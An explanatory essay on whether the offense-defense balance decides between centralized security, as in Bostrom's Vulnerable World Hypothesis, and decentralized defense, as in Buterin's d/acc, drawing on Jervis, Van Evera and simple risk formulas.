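# Does the Offense-Defense Balance Decide Between Central Control and Decentralized Defense?

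## What is the dispute, and why does it turn on offense and defense?

The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack successfully relative to how hard it is to prevent or survive an attack. Scholars of international relations use it to explain why states that want peace sometimes go to war. The same idea is also part of a newer dispute about how a civilization with very powerful technology could survive. Some writers think such a civilization would need centralized security, meaning one authority able to monitor and stop dangerous acts everywhere. Others favor pluralistic security, in which many independent actors provide protection and none can command the rest.

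The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that some future invention might make the devastation of civilization extremely likely by default. He argued that general protection against such inventions requires much stronger global governance and much stronger preventive policing, which stops dangerous acts before they happen. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, recommended in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that people instead build technologies that make defense easier and work without large central actors, so that nobody has to trust a small group with extreme power.

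Both positions are more qualified than the contrast suggests. Bostrom claims only a *pro tanto* reason for central control, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and he leaves open whether such an invention exists. Buterin concedes that defensive technology does not work in every domain. In a later essay, *d/acc* (2025), he also says that if legal liability proved too weak a restraint on dangerous AI, he would support a capability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

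### The two conditionals

Much of the disagreement rests on two if-then claims:

- **The offense conditional:** if offense dominates, security needs central control.
- **The defense conditional:** if defense dominates, many independent actors can be secure.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject the other. For example, someone might think that offense dominance forces centralization, but also that strong defenses would leave people at the mercy of whoever rules inside them. Under the offense conditional, central control is necessary for security, but it may not be sufficient or worth its drawbacks. Neither conditional covers a world in which the advantage is small, or in which attackers have it in biology and defenders have it in computing.

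Versions of both conditionals are older than the present dispute. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) wrote that the easier it is to destroy a state, the more reason it has to join a larger and more secure unit. That is close to the offense conditional, but Jervis added that a vulnerable state may instead stay independent, distrust everyone, keep a large army and attack at the slightest provocation. Joining a larger unit is therefore only one possible response to vulnerability, and not obviously the most likely. On defense, Jervis held that if states are of roughly equal size, a large enough defensive advantage would make aggression next to impossible and international anarchy "relatively unimportant".

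Buterin comes close to stating both conditionals in *d/acc*. He writes that decentralized, democratic and liberal political structures do best when defense is easy. When defense is hard, he expects a period of war of all against all and then "rule by the strongest". This supports the offense conditional only in part, because it predicts who would end up in charge but not whether anyone would be safe under them. Still, Bostrom and Buterin roughly agree on where offense dominance pushes a society. Bostrom takes this as a reason to prepare strong institutions in advance, while Buterin wants to shift the balance before society is pushed there.

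### What makes the balance a crux

*Crux*, by Bensinger, Raemon and gjm on the discussion site LessWrong, defines a belief C as a crux for another belief B if changing one's mind about C would also change one's mind a lot about B. *Double Crux*, by Duncan Sabien, extends the idea to two people. A double crux is a statement they disagree about that could change either person's mind on the original question. In Sabien's example, two people who disagree about school uniforms make progress once they both accept that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying and should not if they don't. The remaining question is whether uniforms prevent bullying, which evidence can help answer.

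If both sides accepted the two conditionals, their dispute over surveillance and world government would depend only on whether attack or defense has the advantage, and the recommendation would change with the answer.

Bostrom's case for surveillance and global governance depends largely, but not entirely, on the offense-defense balance. He says the strength of the case is roughly proportional to the probability that a civilization-wrecking invention lies ahead, and good evidence that defenses will keep up would lower that probability. But one of his scenarios, "worse global warming", has no attacker. In it, a great many people each do slight damage for ordinary economic reasons, and the total is catastrophic. Findings about offense and defense would not weaken a case for global governance based on that scenario.

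The offense-defense balance is less decisive for Buterin because he has a second reason to distrust central control. He writes that "the center is often itself the source of risk", and points to the possibility that government-funded research on making viruses more dangerous caused the Covid pandemic. To favor central control, he would have to believe both that offense dominates and that the central authority was less dangerous than the attackers it was meant to stop.

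### The security dilemma

The security dilemma explains how independent actors can endanger one another without meaning harm. Jervis defines it as a situation in which much of what a state does to make itself safer leaves other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows protect it without threatening the neighbors, but states rarely have such purely defensive options, because an army that can hold a border can often cross it.

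Suppose two states, A and B, want only to keep what they have, but A is unsure of B and adds ten units of arms. What happens next depends on what Jervis calls the offense-defense balance, which he frames as whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If half a dollar is enough, B answers A's ten units with five, A answers with two and a half, and the additions die away after the two sides have bought about twenty units between them. If it takes two dollars, B answers with twenty, A answers with forty, and the race has no natural stopping point. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate Jervis's mechanism, in which each reaction is smaller than the one that provoked it when defense is cheaper.

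The balance also affects what states do with the weapons they already have. If striking first wins, then waiting is dangerous, and a state that expects war has reason to start it. Jervis found a natural comparison in 1914. Europe's armies believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other side's mobilization, and they rushed at each other. The same governments knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications protected fleets in harbor, so each navy prepared to defend itself. (The armies were wrong about the land war, as trenches and machine guns soon showed, but they acted on what they believed.)

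Jervis's other variable is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. B has little to fear if A builds fortresses, which cannot move, but if A buys tanks, B cannot know whether A plans to invade or to repel an invasion. When states can tell the two kinds of weapon apart, peaceful states can recognize each other, an aggressor's preparations give warning, and a treaty can ban the weapons useful for attack. Jervis thought that a defensive advantage only eases the dilemma, whereas a clear difference between the weapons "comes close to abolishing it".

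But it is often unclear whether a weapon is offensive or defensive. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that it depends on which end of the weapon you are looking at. Anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses to cover the battlefield. Some danger remains even when the difference is clear. If the attacker's advantage is large enough, even a peaceful state may find pure defense too expensive and buy weapons that everyone will recognize as offensive.

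*The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) points out a gap in the account. Uncertainty about a rival's motives is not by itself a reason to assume the worst, so it does not explain why rational states should grow more hostile as they arm. One possible explanation is that B thinks A may already feel safe. B would then see A's new weapons as a sign of greed and have reason to fear A more.

The dilemma supports an argument for central authority that doesn't assume anyone is malicious. Bostrom relies on it in his "safe first strike" scenario, in which nuclear technology lets whichever side attacks first survive nearly unharmed. Mutual fear could then be enough to start a war. The danger depends on the rivals' relationship as well as on technology. Bostrom remarks that the scenario would be much less alarming if they felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

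### What a singleton is

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The term is deliberately broad and covers forms of central control other than a world state with ministries and a police force.

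A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart, including one that enforced a few background rules and otherwise left people alone. It could also be a moral code that enforces itself. If the code tells its followers to favor one another, then once enough people follow it and can detect who doesn't, outsiders have a selfish reason to join, and the code may spread to everyone. Bostrom counts such a code as a singleton if it then coordinates behavior at the level of world society, even though it has no capital city or ruler.

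These forms of singleton can all solve global coordination problems, such as halting an arms race, but they may otherwise differ widely. A singleton may contain many different people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

This breadth matters for the offense conditional because "security needs a singleton" is a weaker claim than "security needs one authority that watches everybody", and an argument for the weaker claim does not establish the stronger one. Some of the more attractive forms of singleton may also be unavailable when they are needed. A self-enforcing code, for example, depends on people responding to incentives, so it would do little to stop someone willing to die in order to destroy a city.

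### Why the balance may change at maturity

Technological maturity is a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. It matters here because today's offense-defense balance depends partly on the order in which inventions happened to arrive. A weapon may appear decades before a defense against it, or a defense may work only until someone finds a way around it. At maturity, attackers and defenders would both have nearly every possible technology, so the order of invention would matter little.

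Bostrom describes periods of vulnerability that begin with a destructive discovery and end when protection becomes affordable. But he also allows that protection against some weapons, perhaps including nuclear weapons, may be impossible, and that offense might keep the advantage even when technology is mature. In that case, inventing the defenses first would only delay the problem.

Both conditionals therefore need to specify when offense or defense dominates. If offense dominates now but not later, the offense conditional supports central control for a limited period, whereas if offense dominates at maturity, it supports permanent central control. But an authority set up to meet a temporary danger might outlast it. Bostrom thinks that surveillance and other security technologies could make a singleton perpetually stable, and Buterin fears a totalitarian regime that stays "locked in" forever.

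### Three kinds of threat

"Offense" means different things depending on who is attacking whom, and the debate often runs three cases together.

One case is states attacking other states, which Jervis devised his two variables to explain. The attackers are few, they have territory and populations to lose, and threats of retaliation can restrain them. Nuclear weapons are an unusual example because nobody can defend a city against them, yet Jervis judged their effect equivalent to a defensive advantage, since the attacker would be destroyed in turn. Bostrom prescribes global governance for threats from states. He doubts that stronger domestic policing would help, and notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and persuade its people.

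The threat of retaliation is much less effective against small groups that attack everyone. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few people who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them, and by definition punishment would not deter them. The number of possible attackers also matters far more than it does among states. Against a weapon that anyone could build, a defense that stopped nearly all attackers might still fail, so Bostrom proposes preventive policing for this case.

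The remaining case is rulers attacking their own people. This is a major concern for Buterin, who worries that surveillance, AI and robot armies would let an elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, hold down an entire country. Bostrom treats it mainly as a possible downside of central control. He includes it among civilizational vulnerabilities only in an endnote, as a special case in which regimes kill enough of their own subjects to devastate civilization. He defines devastation as at least the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade. A lasting tyranny that killed fewer people and kept the economy running would not meet that definition, even if its control were complete.

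One technology can move these balances in opposite directions. Cameras that help the police find a bomb-maker also help a government find the people who organized a protest. Encryption protects both the bomb-maker and the protesters.

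## What does "offense dominance" mean?

Two people can agree about everything a weapon does and still disagree about whether it favors offense, because they may be measuring different things. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) note that accounts of the balance differ on what counts as an attack and what the attacker wants, so they often prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance, which exists only relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. Historians who trace how "the" balance has changed usually mean the balance for European states trying to capture territory. Evidence about European armies may have little bearing on the other attackers who worry Bostrom and Buterin.

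### Ease of conquest

Jervis's definition concerns land warfare. Offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its territory than to defend one's own, and defense has the advantage when the reverse is true. One way to make this more precise is his comparison of spending on defense with spending on attack.

Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a country has an army worth $1 billion and a neighbor would need $3 billion worth of forces to take land from it, the ratio is 3 to 1. A higher ratio is better for the defender. The ratio depends on what the defender has deployed, so it can change as the defender spends more. As Garfinkel and Dafoe point out, this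 definition therefore doesn't assume that if $3 million just overcomes $1 million, $6 million must just overcome $2 million. That assumption can easily fail, since a wall along half a border is worth much less than half as much as a complete one.

Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, also defines the balance by how easy conquest is, but he counts nearly everything that affects this, including military technology and doctrine, geography, social order and diplomacy. Two states with identical weapons can therefore face very different balances. Oceans and great size protect the United States, while much of Israel's industry and population lies close to exposed frontiers. A popular government can arm its citizens for guerrilla war. Sparta could not, and it feared that an invading army would grow as it advanced, because slaves and dissident tribes would join it. Defensive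 alliances, collective security systems and neutral powers that side with the weaker party all give an aggressor more opponents.

Including diplomacy makes the balance harder to use in an argument about political institutions. Suppose new weapons make small states easy to conquer, and the small states respond with an alliance strong enough to deter every aggressor. Offense still dominates if the balance depends only on weapons, but defense now dominates if it also depends on alliances. The broader definition makes the offense conditional, which holds that security needs central control if offense dominates, very hard to refute. Any arrangement that kept independent states safe from conquest would count as evidence that offense did not dominate.

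Van Evera also uses "offense dominant" in a weaker sense than the words suggest. He thinks conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he applies the term whenever offense is easier than usual. In one of his illustrations, attackers need three times the defender's forces in one world and one and a half times in another. The second world is more dangerous, but even there a state could hold off a neighbor of its own size. In most of the historical periods called "offense-dominant", then, defenders had only lost some of their advantage. Those periods are weak evidence about a world in which attacking is easier than defending, which is where the offense conditional is most plausible.

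### The balance as a formula

A contest success function gives the chance that an attack succeeds from what each side has invested. Economists use such functions to study lobbying and lawsuits as well as war. A simple one is

p = A / (A + dD)

where p is the probability that the attack succeeds, A is spending on attack, D is spending on defense, and d is the defender's advantage. Each dollar of defense counts for as much as d dollars of attack.

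Suppose each side spends $100 million. If d = 1, neither side has an advantage, and the attack succeeds with probability 100/(100 + 100), or 1/2. If d = 9, the probability is 100/(100 + 900), or 1/10. If d = 1/9, the attacker has the advantage, and the probability is 9/10. Offense dominance in the strict sense means d is less than 1. In Van Evera's looser sense, a fall in d from 9 to 3 might count as offense dominance, although an attacker with equal resources would still fail three times out of four.

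Van Evera suggests two measures of the overall balance, and the formula shows how they are related. One is the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a target with comparable resources. Setting A equal to D gives 1/(1 + d), which is how the figures above came out. The other is the resource advantage an aggressor needs for a given chance of success. Rearranging the formula gives

A/D = d × p/(1 − p)

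With d = 9, an attacker needs nine times the defender's spending for an even chance of success, and 81 times for a 90 percent chance. But even with d = 1, an attacker who wants a 90 percent chance must outspend the defender nine to one. A report that "attackers need a nine-to-one advantage" could therefore describe a strong defense, or evenly matched technology and a cautious attacker. The ratio means little unless the chance of success is also given. This matters particularly for terrorism, because a group willing to fail nine times out of ten can attack with a much smaller budget than a general would accept.

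Garfinkel and Dafoe use a more general function, F(A, D), which gives the degree of success an attacker can expect from any pair of investments. Success need not be all or nothing. It could be the area of land captured, or the share of a power grid that a cyberattack shuts down. They treat Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio as a special case in which the attack either succeeds or fails and the attacker spends just enough to be certain of success. (In the simple formula above, no finite sum buys certainty as long as the defender spends anything.)

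The investments also need a unit. Garfinkel and Dafoe list money, military capabilities such as armored divisions, and utility, meaning how much each side really gives up. A suicide bombing is cheap in money, but almost everyone would lose an enormous amount of utility by carrying one out. A person who wants to die may lose little. If most people have the means to carry out an attack and hardly anyone does, the reason may be that they would lose too much utility. In that case, the distribution of motives protects society, and better defensive technology contributes little.

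The simple formula keeps d constant, so doubling both sides' spending changes nothing, but in Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of invasions and cyberattacks the level of spending matters. The formula also takes A and D as given, although in practice each side responds to the other. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose their own arms levels and finds that their welfare falls and then rises as offensive advantage grows, so more offense is not always worse, even for states that want to be left alone.

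### Attacks other than conquest

The advantage of striking first is separate from the cost of attack and defense. Jervis treated both as aspects of the balance, but Glaser and Kaufmann argued for separating them, and Garfinkel and Dafoe do so too. An invented example shows why. Two rivals each have 100 missiles in the open, and each missile carries enough warheads to destroy three of the other side's. Whoever fires first can destroy all 100 enemy missiles with 34 and keep 66. The rivals have spent the same amount on the same weapons, yet waiting is dangerous for both. If both put their missiles on submarines that the other cannot find, the reason to hurry disappears, even though the missiles are as destructive as before.

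Another measure is the damage an attacker can do per dollar spent. Van Evera mentions a similar military measure, the ratio of losses when an offensive force attacks a defensive force of equal cost. That ratio covers only armies, whereas damage per dollar can also include civilian deaths and wrecked infrastructure, so it suits sabotage and terrorism, where the attacker does not want to hold ground. However, damage per dollar leaves out prevention. Arson does a great deal of damage for the price of a box of matches, but few people conclude that cities are offense-dominant. Most people do not want to burn down houses, and fire codes and fire brigades limit what the rest can do.

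A further measure is the number of people who could each cause a catastrophe. Bostrom does not define the offense-defense balance this way, but his idea of an "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would cause such a catastrophe if they could, suggests why this number matters. Suppose that one person in a million would use a civilization-destroying weapon if they had access to it. If 1,000 people have access, the chance that at least one of them would use it is about 0.1 percent. If ten million people have access to the same weapon, and the same share would use it, the expected number of users is ten, and the chance that there are none is less than one in 20,000.

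This measure can give a different answer from d. If d = 99, an attacker who matches the defender's spending has only a 1 percent chance of success. That is a huge defensive advantage against a single attacker, but if 300 people attack independently, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 95 percent. This calculation assumes that each attacker can match the defender's spending and that the defender's whole budget works against every attacker. The probability would be lower if the attackers were poorer, and higher if the defender had to divide its budget among them. If a single success is catastrophic, a society can be very well defended against each attack and still be unlikely to survive all of them.

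Buterin's sense of "attack" is the broadest. In *My techno-optimism*, he uses it for doing things that go against other people's interests and that they feel a need to react to. This covers invasions and pandemics, but also scams and propaganda campaigns. The breadth suits his purposes because he wants to know whether people can look after themselves in general, and someone who is safe from invasion may still lose their savings to fraud. But the definition has no unit of measurement, and it sometimes leaves open who the attacker is. A shop that undercuts its rival and a court that enforces a debt both act against someone's interests. Calling technology "defense-favoring" in this sense therefore requires a prior view about which interests deserve protection.

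### Nuclear weapons as a test

Whether nuclear weapons are offense-dominant depends on the definition, though the basic facts are not much in dispute. A single warhead can destroy a city and costs very little compared with the damage it does, and intercepting a large attack is extremely hard. But conquering a state is almost impossible if it has a secure second strike, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive any attack to destroy the attacker in return.

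Nuclear weapons favor defense when the balance is measured by the ease of taking territory, as Jervis judged. When he wrote in 1978, deterring a direct attack cost the United States less than one percent of its gross national product. Both superpowers could have a secure second strike at the same time. If one spent heavily on trying to destroy the other's weapons, the other could offset this by spending far less on protecting them. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio gives a similar result, because no realistic sum would buy forces able to occupy a state with a secure second strike without provoking its retaliation. Van Evera says that thermonuclear weapons gave defense an "overwhelming advantage". He adds that the superpowers' militaries adopted offensive doctrines during the Cold War but could not find an offensive answer to these weapons.

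In Jervis's account, this defensive advantage rests on each side's belief that the other would rather run a high risk of total destruction than give up its vital interests. Unlike a fortress, it would not physically stop an attacker who did not believe this or did not mind dying.

If the objective is to protect cities, the same weapons favor offense. If interceptors stop each warhead with 90 percent probability, independently of the others, at least one of ten warheads gets through about 65 percent of the time, and the attacker can always add more. In the formula, d is very small when success means destroying a city and very large when it means conquering a country. These weapons also favor offense when measured by damage per unit spent, and almost no other weapon does more damage for the money.

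The advantage of striking first depends on how states deploy their weapons. Unprotected missiles and many bombers are useful only if they are launched before the enemy destroys them, while missile submarines can wait. Jervis noticed that under mutual deterrence, the "offensive" weapons are the ones that protect people. A state that could shield its population from retaliation would be free to attack. This was one reason for limiting ballistic missile defenses by treaty, and it explains why some arms control supporters opposed defenses around cities but favored them around missile fields.

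Nuclear weapons are far from offense-dominant if the standard is how many people could cause a catastrophe, because only nine states have them and only a small number of people in each could start a nuclear war. They would become offense-dominant by this standard if anyone could build one from ordinary materials, as in Bostrom's thought experiment. In Buterin's broad sense, the result is mixed. A nuclear-armed state can threaten neighbors who have no such weapons, which goes against their interests, but the same arsenal protects its owner from invasion.

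### What each definition implies for governance

The definitions describe different dangers, so they imply different remedies. The table compares the definitions, and its nuclear column assumes that both sides have a secure second strike.

| Measure | Do nuclear weapons favor offense? | Remedy if offense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of taking territory | No | Alliances or a common government |
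| Attacker's cost relative to defender's | No, for conquest; yes, for destroying cities | Pooled defense budgets or larger political units |
| Ease of conquest, with geography, social order and diplomacy included | No | Stronger alliances, buffer zones or popular government |
| Advantage of striking first | No, but yes if the weapons are vulnerable | Arms control and weapons that can survive an attack |
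| Damage per unit spent | Yes | Depends on who the attackers are |
| Number of people able to cause a catastrophe | No, while few people control them | Monitoring individuals or restricting access to the means |
| Any act against others' interests | Yes for threats, no for invasion | No single remedy |

The argument for a common government is clearest when conquest is easy. Suppose an attacker needs to spend only half as much as the defender. A state is then secure only if it spends more than twice as much as its strongest rival, and two rivals cannot both do that. Making all states richer or equal does not help. The states could end the rivalry by merging, or they could form an alliance that turns against any member that attacks another. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones, 2001) lists a related prediction of offense-defense theory, that states tend to be larger and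 fewer when territory is easy to conquer, because only large ones survive.

An alliance might not be enough. Van Evera thinks that when offense is strong, states content with what they have cooperate more closely against aggressors, because each knows that its neighbor's defeat could lead to its own. But he also thinks that strong offense makes allies harder to protect, since an attacker may overrun them before help arrives. He judges that the effects that reinforce offense dominance outweigh the closer cooperation. If he is right, a loose alliance is a poor substitute for forces already in place, which supports closer union but is not enough to justify a world government.

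Dealing with a first-strike advantage requires much less. Two rivals can reduce it by agreement, or each can do so alone by moving its weapons somewhere safer. They don't need a higher authority, although one might help them verify an agreement, and they don't need to know what their citizens do at home.

When many individuals could each cause a catastrophe, alliances and hotlines between states do not stop them. Someone has to find these individuals or keep the necessary materials and knowledge out of their hands. This is the case in which offense dominance leads most directly to surveillance. It does not strictly require a world state, because many governments could each watch their own people. But every government would have to do this well enough, which is an argument for global coordination.

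Even when attacks do a lot of damage per dollar, the right remedy depends on who can attack, because retaliation may deter a few governments but not thousands of unknown people. Buterin's broad sense is even less useful for choosing a remedy, since a community may need a police force against one kind of attack and a spam filter against another. Anyone who argues that "offense dominates, so we need central control" should therefore be able to say which measure of offense dominance they mean. For example, evidence that missiles beat interceptors supports arms control, but not monitoring private citizens.

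### Is the notion too vague to use?

The political scientist Jack Levy surveyed the earlier literature in *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984) and found that writers had used the term for several different things, including territorial conquest, relative spending and the incentive to strike first. He concluded that the notion was too vague and broad to be useful in theoretical work, though he thought many of the variables bundled into it might be useful on their own.

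Later definitions are also disputed. According to Lynn-Jones, critics object that Van Evera's version includes so many variables that nobody could measure it. They also say its main prediction, that war is more likely when conquest is easy, is nearly true by definition. Critics of Glaser and Kaufmann say their version leaves out how the two sides' choices interact in war and confuses the balance with power and military skill. Others have tested various definitions against the outcomes of battles and the frequency of wars, and concluded that the theory fails.

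Lynn-Jones rejects many of the standard criticisms, but he agrees that scholars should stop looking for "the" offense-defense balance. He proposes keeping several theories, each with its own definition, and sorts the existing definitions into four families. In the first, technology sets a single balance for the whole world. In the second, geography and domestic politics matter too, so the balance may vary by region. The third and fourth apply only to a particular pair of states. The third considers factors such as technology, geography and nationalism, while the fourth emphasizes military skill and how each state uses its forces. His proposal is close to Levy's, except that Lynn-Jones keeps the term "offense-defense balance."

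Glaser and Kaufmann think that critics have exaggerated how hard the balance is to measure. Lynn-Jones, who is less optimistic, compares measuring the technological version to measuring inflation, where governments settle for a somewhat arbitrary basket of goods because it at least shows trends. He imagines an annual exercise at the US Army's training center at Fort Irwin, California. A defending commander would spend a fixed sum on any conventional weapons on the market and then hold a position. An attacking commander would get more and more money until the attack succeeded in, say, 70 or 90 percent of trials. The final sum would be the year's balance. This amounts to finding a point on a contest success function by experiment. The choice of percentage would be harmless as long as it stayed the same from year to year.

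Researchers still apply the older definitions to particular cases. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda apply four indicators from Glaser and Kaufmann (cost, territorial goals, optimality and force employment) to drones in the defense of Taiwan. They argue that drones can help the defender by increasing the attacker's losses and complicating its logistics, provided Taiwan can buy them cheaply, keep producing them and adapt its doctrine. A result like this is useful because it specifies the attacker, the defender and the objective.

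The same discipline would help in the dispute over central control. "Biotechnology favors offense" could mean that a pathogen costs less to make than a vaccine, that an outbreak does more damage per dollar than a bomb, or that a hundred thousand people could each start an outbreak. Researchers could investigate each claim separately, but only the last would bear directly on whether governments need to watch individuals. Even then, the danger would also depend on how many of those people want to start an outbreak and how likely each attempt is to succeed.

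## Why does Bostrom think a vulnerable world needs central control?

How many people could cause a catastrophe, and how many of them would, are the main quantities in Bostrom's argument for surveillance. He joins it to an argument about states, and together they run roughly as follows:

1. If technology keeps developing, civilization will at some point acquire capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely under today's world order.
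2. Halting technological development altogether is unrealistic, and would be ruinous if it succeeded.
3. Milder measures, such as deterrence or control of materials, work against some of these capabilities but not against all of them.
4. Extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance would together work against most of them.
5. There is therefore a reason to develop both, and it is stronger the more probable premise 1 is.

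Premise 1 is the vulnerable world hypothesis.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Each ball is an invention, broadly defined to include scientific ideas, institutions and ideologies, and it cannot be put back once drawn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

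Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that it had instead been enough to pass an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because he would have had to tell other physicists why they shouldn't publish, and some would have found the method without him. If the government had closed the physics departments, the expelled students would have speculated about the reason. Police could have seized some batteries and glass, but not all. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, attackers destroy many cities, and the survivors live without electricity or glass, among paid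 informants and frequent police raids.

Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives a reason to take the story seriously. A kiloton of explosive energy would cost roughly $50,000 if bought as electricity at five cents a kilowatt-hour, and an American B83 bomb costs about $8,000 per kiloton. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build because nobody knows an easy way to make the material, not because of the price of energy, and no one could have known this in 1933.

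### The exact hypothesis

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely". The only escape is to move far enough away from what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That is his description of the present world order, and it has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible, even crimes that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
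- **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

International relations scholars use "anarchy" for the absence of an authority above states. Bostrom's term also covers disorder within them. Even well-run states, for example, fail to prevent some murders. Society can withstand these because a murderer usually kills few people.

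The threshold for devastation, 15 percent of humanity dead or world GDP cut by more than half for over a decade, is high by historical standards. According to Bostrom, 15 percent is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu as a share of world population. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less and mostly recovered within a few years. But the threshold is well short of extinction. Bostrom wanted a harm bad enough that people who distrust surveillance or value national sovereignty might reasonably accept more surveillance or less sovereignty to avoid it.

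The hypothesis is a claim about what happens if development continues and the default condition persists. Humanity could therefore live in a vulnerable world and survive by changing that condition.

### Four types of vulnerability

A *Type-1* vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilization. A technology can be harder to use and still meet this definition if a single attack is more destructive. Suppose a semi-skilled team of five needs a year to build one small nuclear device. Bostrom doubts that this would be a civilizational vulnerability, since most cities would probably survive. If the team could instead spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilization would probably be gone within a few years.

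In a *Type-2a* vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. One example is Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario. He imagines a Cold War in which missile submarines were easy to track, one nuclear explosion could wreck other warheads over a much wider area, and nobody could detect a missile launch in time to respond. Neither superpower could then have relied on being able to retaliate.

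In a *Type-2b* vulnerability, many small, profitable acts add up to devastation. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", an imagined case in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than ours, so emissions lead to 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of 3.

*Type-0* vulnerabilities are accidents. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not react. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, other scientists had calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right. Bostrom's purest example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the whole planet into "strange matter". He counts a disaster as Type-0 only if well-coordinated actors would also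 have gone ahead, mistakenly believing that the benefits outweighed the risks. If the actors went ahead because they feared a rival would do so first, the case is Type-2a.

| Type | Example | Main remedy | Is it offense dominance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Experiment that destroys the Earth | Caution, with global governance if others would press ahead | No |
| 1 | Easy nukes | Preventive policing, with global governance if some states refuse to police | Yes, measured by how many people could cause a catastrophe |
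| 2a | Safe first strike | Global governance | Often, as an advantage of striking first |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Global governance, with stronger policing in special cases | No |

Some dangers require both preventive policing and global governance. If one malicious release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single state that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else, even if it did so to respect a constitutional right to privacy. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates. Global warming does not require anyone to stop individual acts in advance, because emissions take time to build up, governments can penalize polluters afterwards, and it does not matter if a few escape. But Bostrom's "runaway mob", a growing mob that kills anyone who refuses to join it, is a Type-2b case that might need intensive policing.

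Bostrom thinks surveillance is central only for Type-1 vulnerabilities, so his case for surveillance depends much more on offense dominance than his case for global governance does.

### How risk grows with the number of actors

Suppose that N actors could each devastate civilization alone, and that each does so in a given year with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does it that year is

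1 − (1 − q)^N

If q is one in 1,000, nine actors produce a yearly risk of about 0.9 percent, while a thousand equally restrained actors produce a yearly risk of 63 percent. To bring the risk from a thousand actors down to 0.9 percent, q would have to fall to about one in 110,000.

Nine states have nuclear weapons, but more than nine people have been able to start a nuclear war. Bostrom cites a claim by Daniel Ellsberg, a former US military analyst, that authority to launch American weapons extended several levels down the chain of command for much of the Cold War. During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases.

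The formula uses the same q for everyone, but q is actually close to zero for nearly everybody and high for a very few. Bostrom thinks the apocalyptic residual may well include more than one in every million people. He offers no measurement, but one in a million is about 8,000 people in a population of 8.3 billion. If each attack killed a million people, roughly one in seven of them would have to succeed, for a total of about 1,250 attacks, to kill 15 percent of humanity. A single successful attack with the pathogen would kill that many.

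### Why milder measures are not enough

Bostrom considers several less drastic responses and thinks many of them are worthwhile, but he argues that none gives general protection, meaning protection against whatever dangerous technology people turn out to invent.

Bostrom calls it hardly realistic to give up technological development entirely, since that would require ending nearly all invention everywhere. He also thinks success would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. But he favors giving up particular lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but would also make bombs easier to build.

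Even if the police were certain to catch every attacker, deterrence would fail against the "apocalyptic residual", Bostrom's term for people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Controlling materials works for plutonium but not for glass and batteries, which are too common to restrict. Secrecy fails once someone else makes the same discovery.

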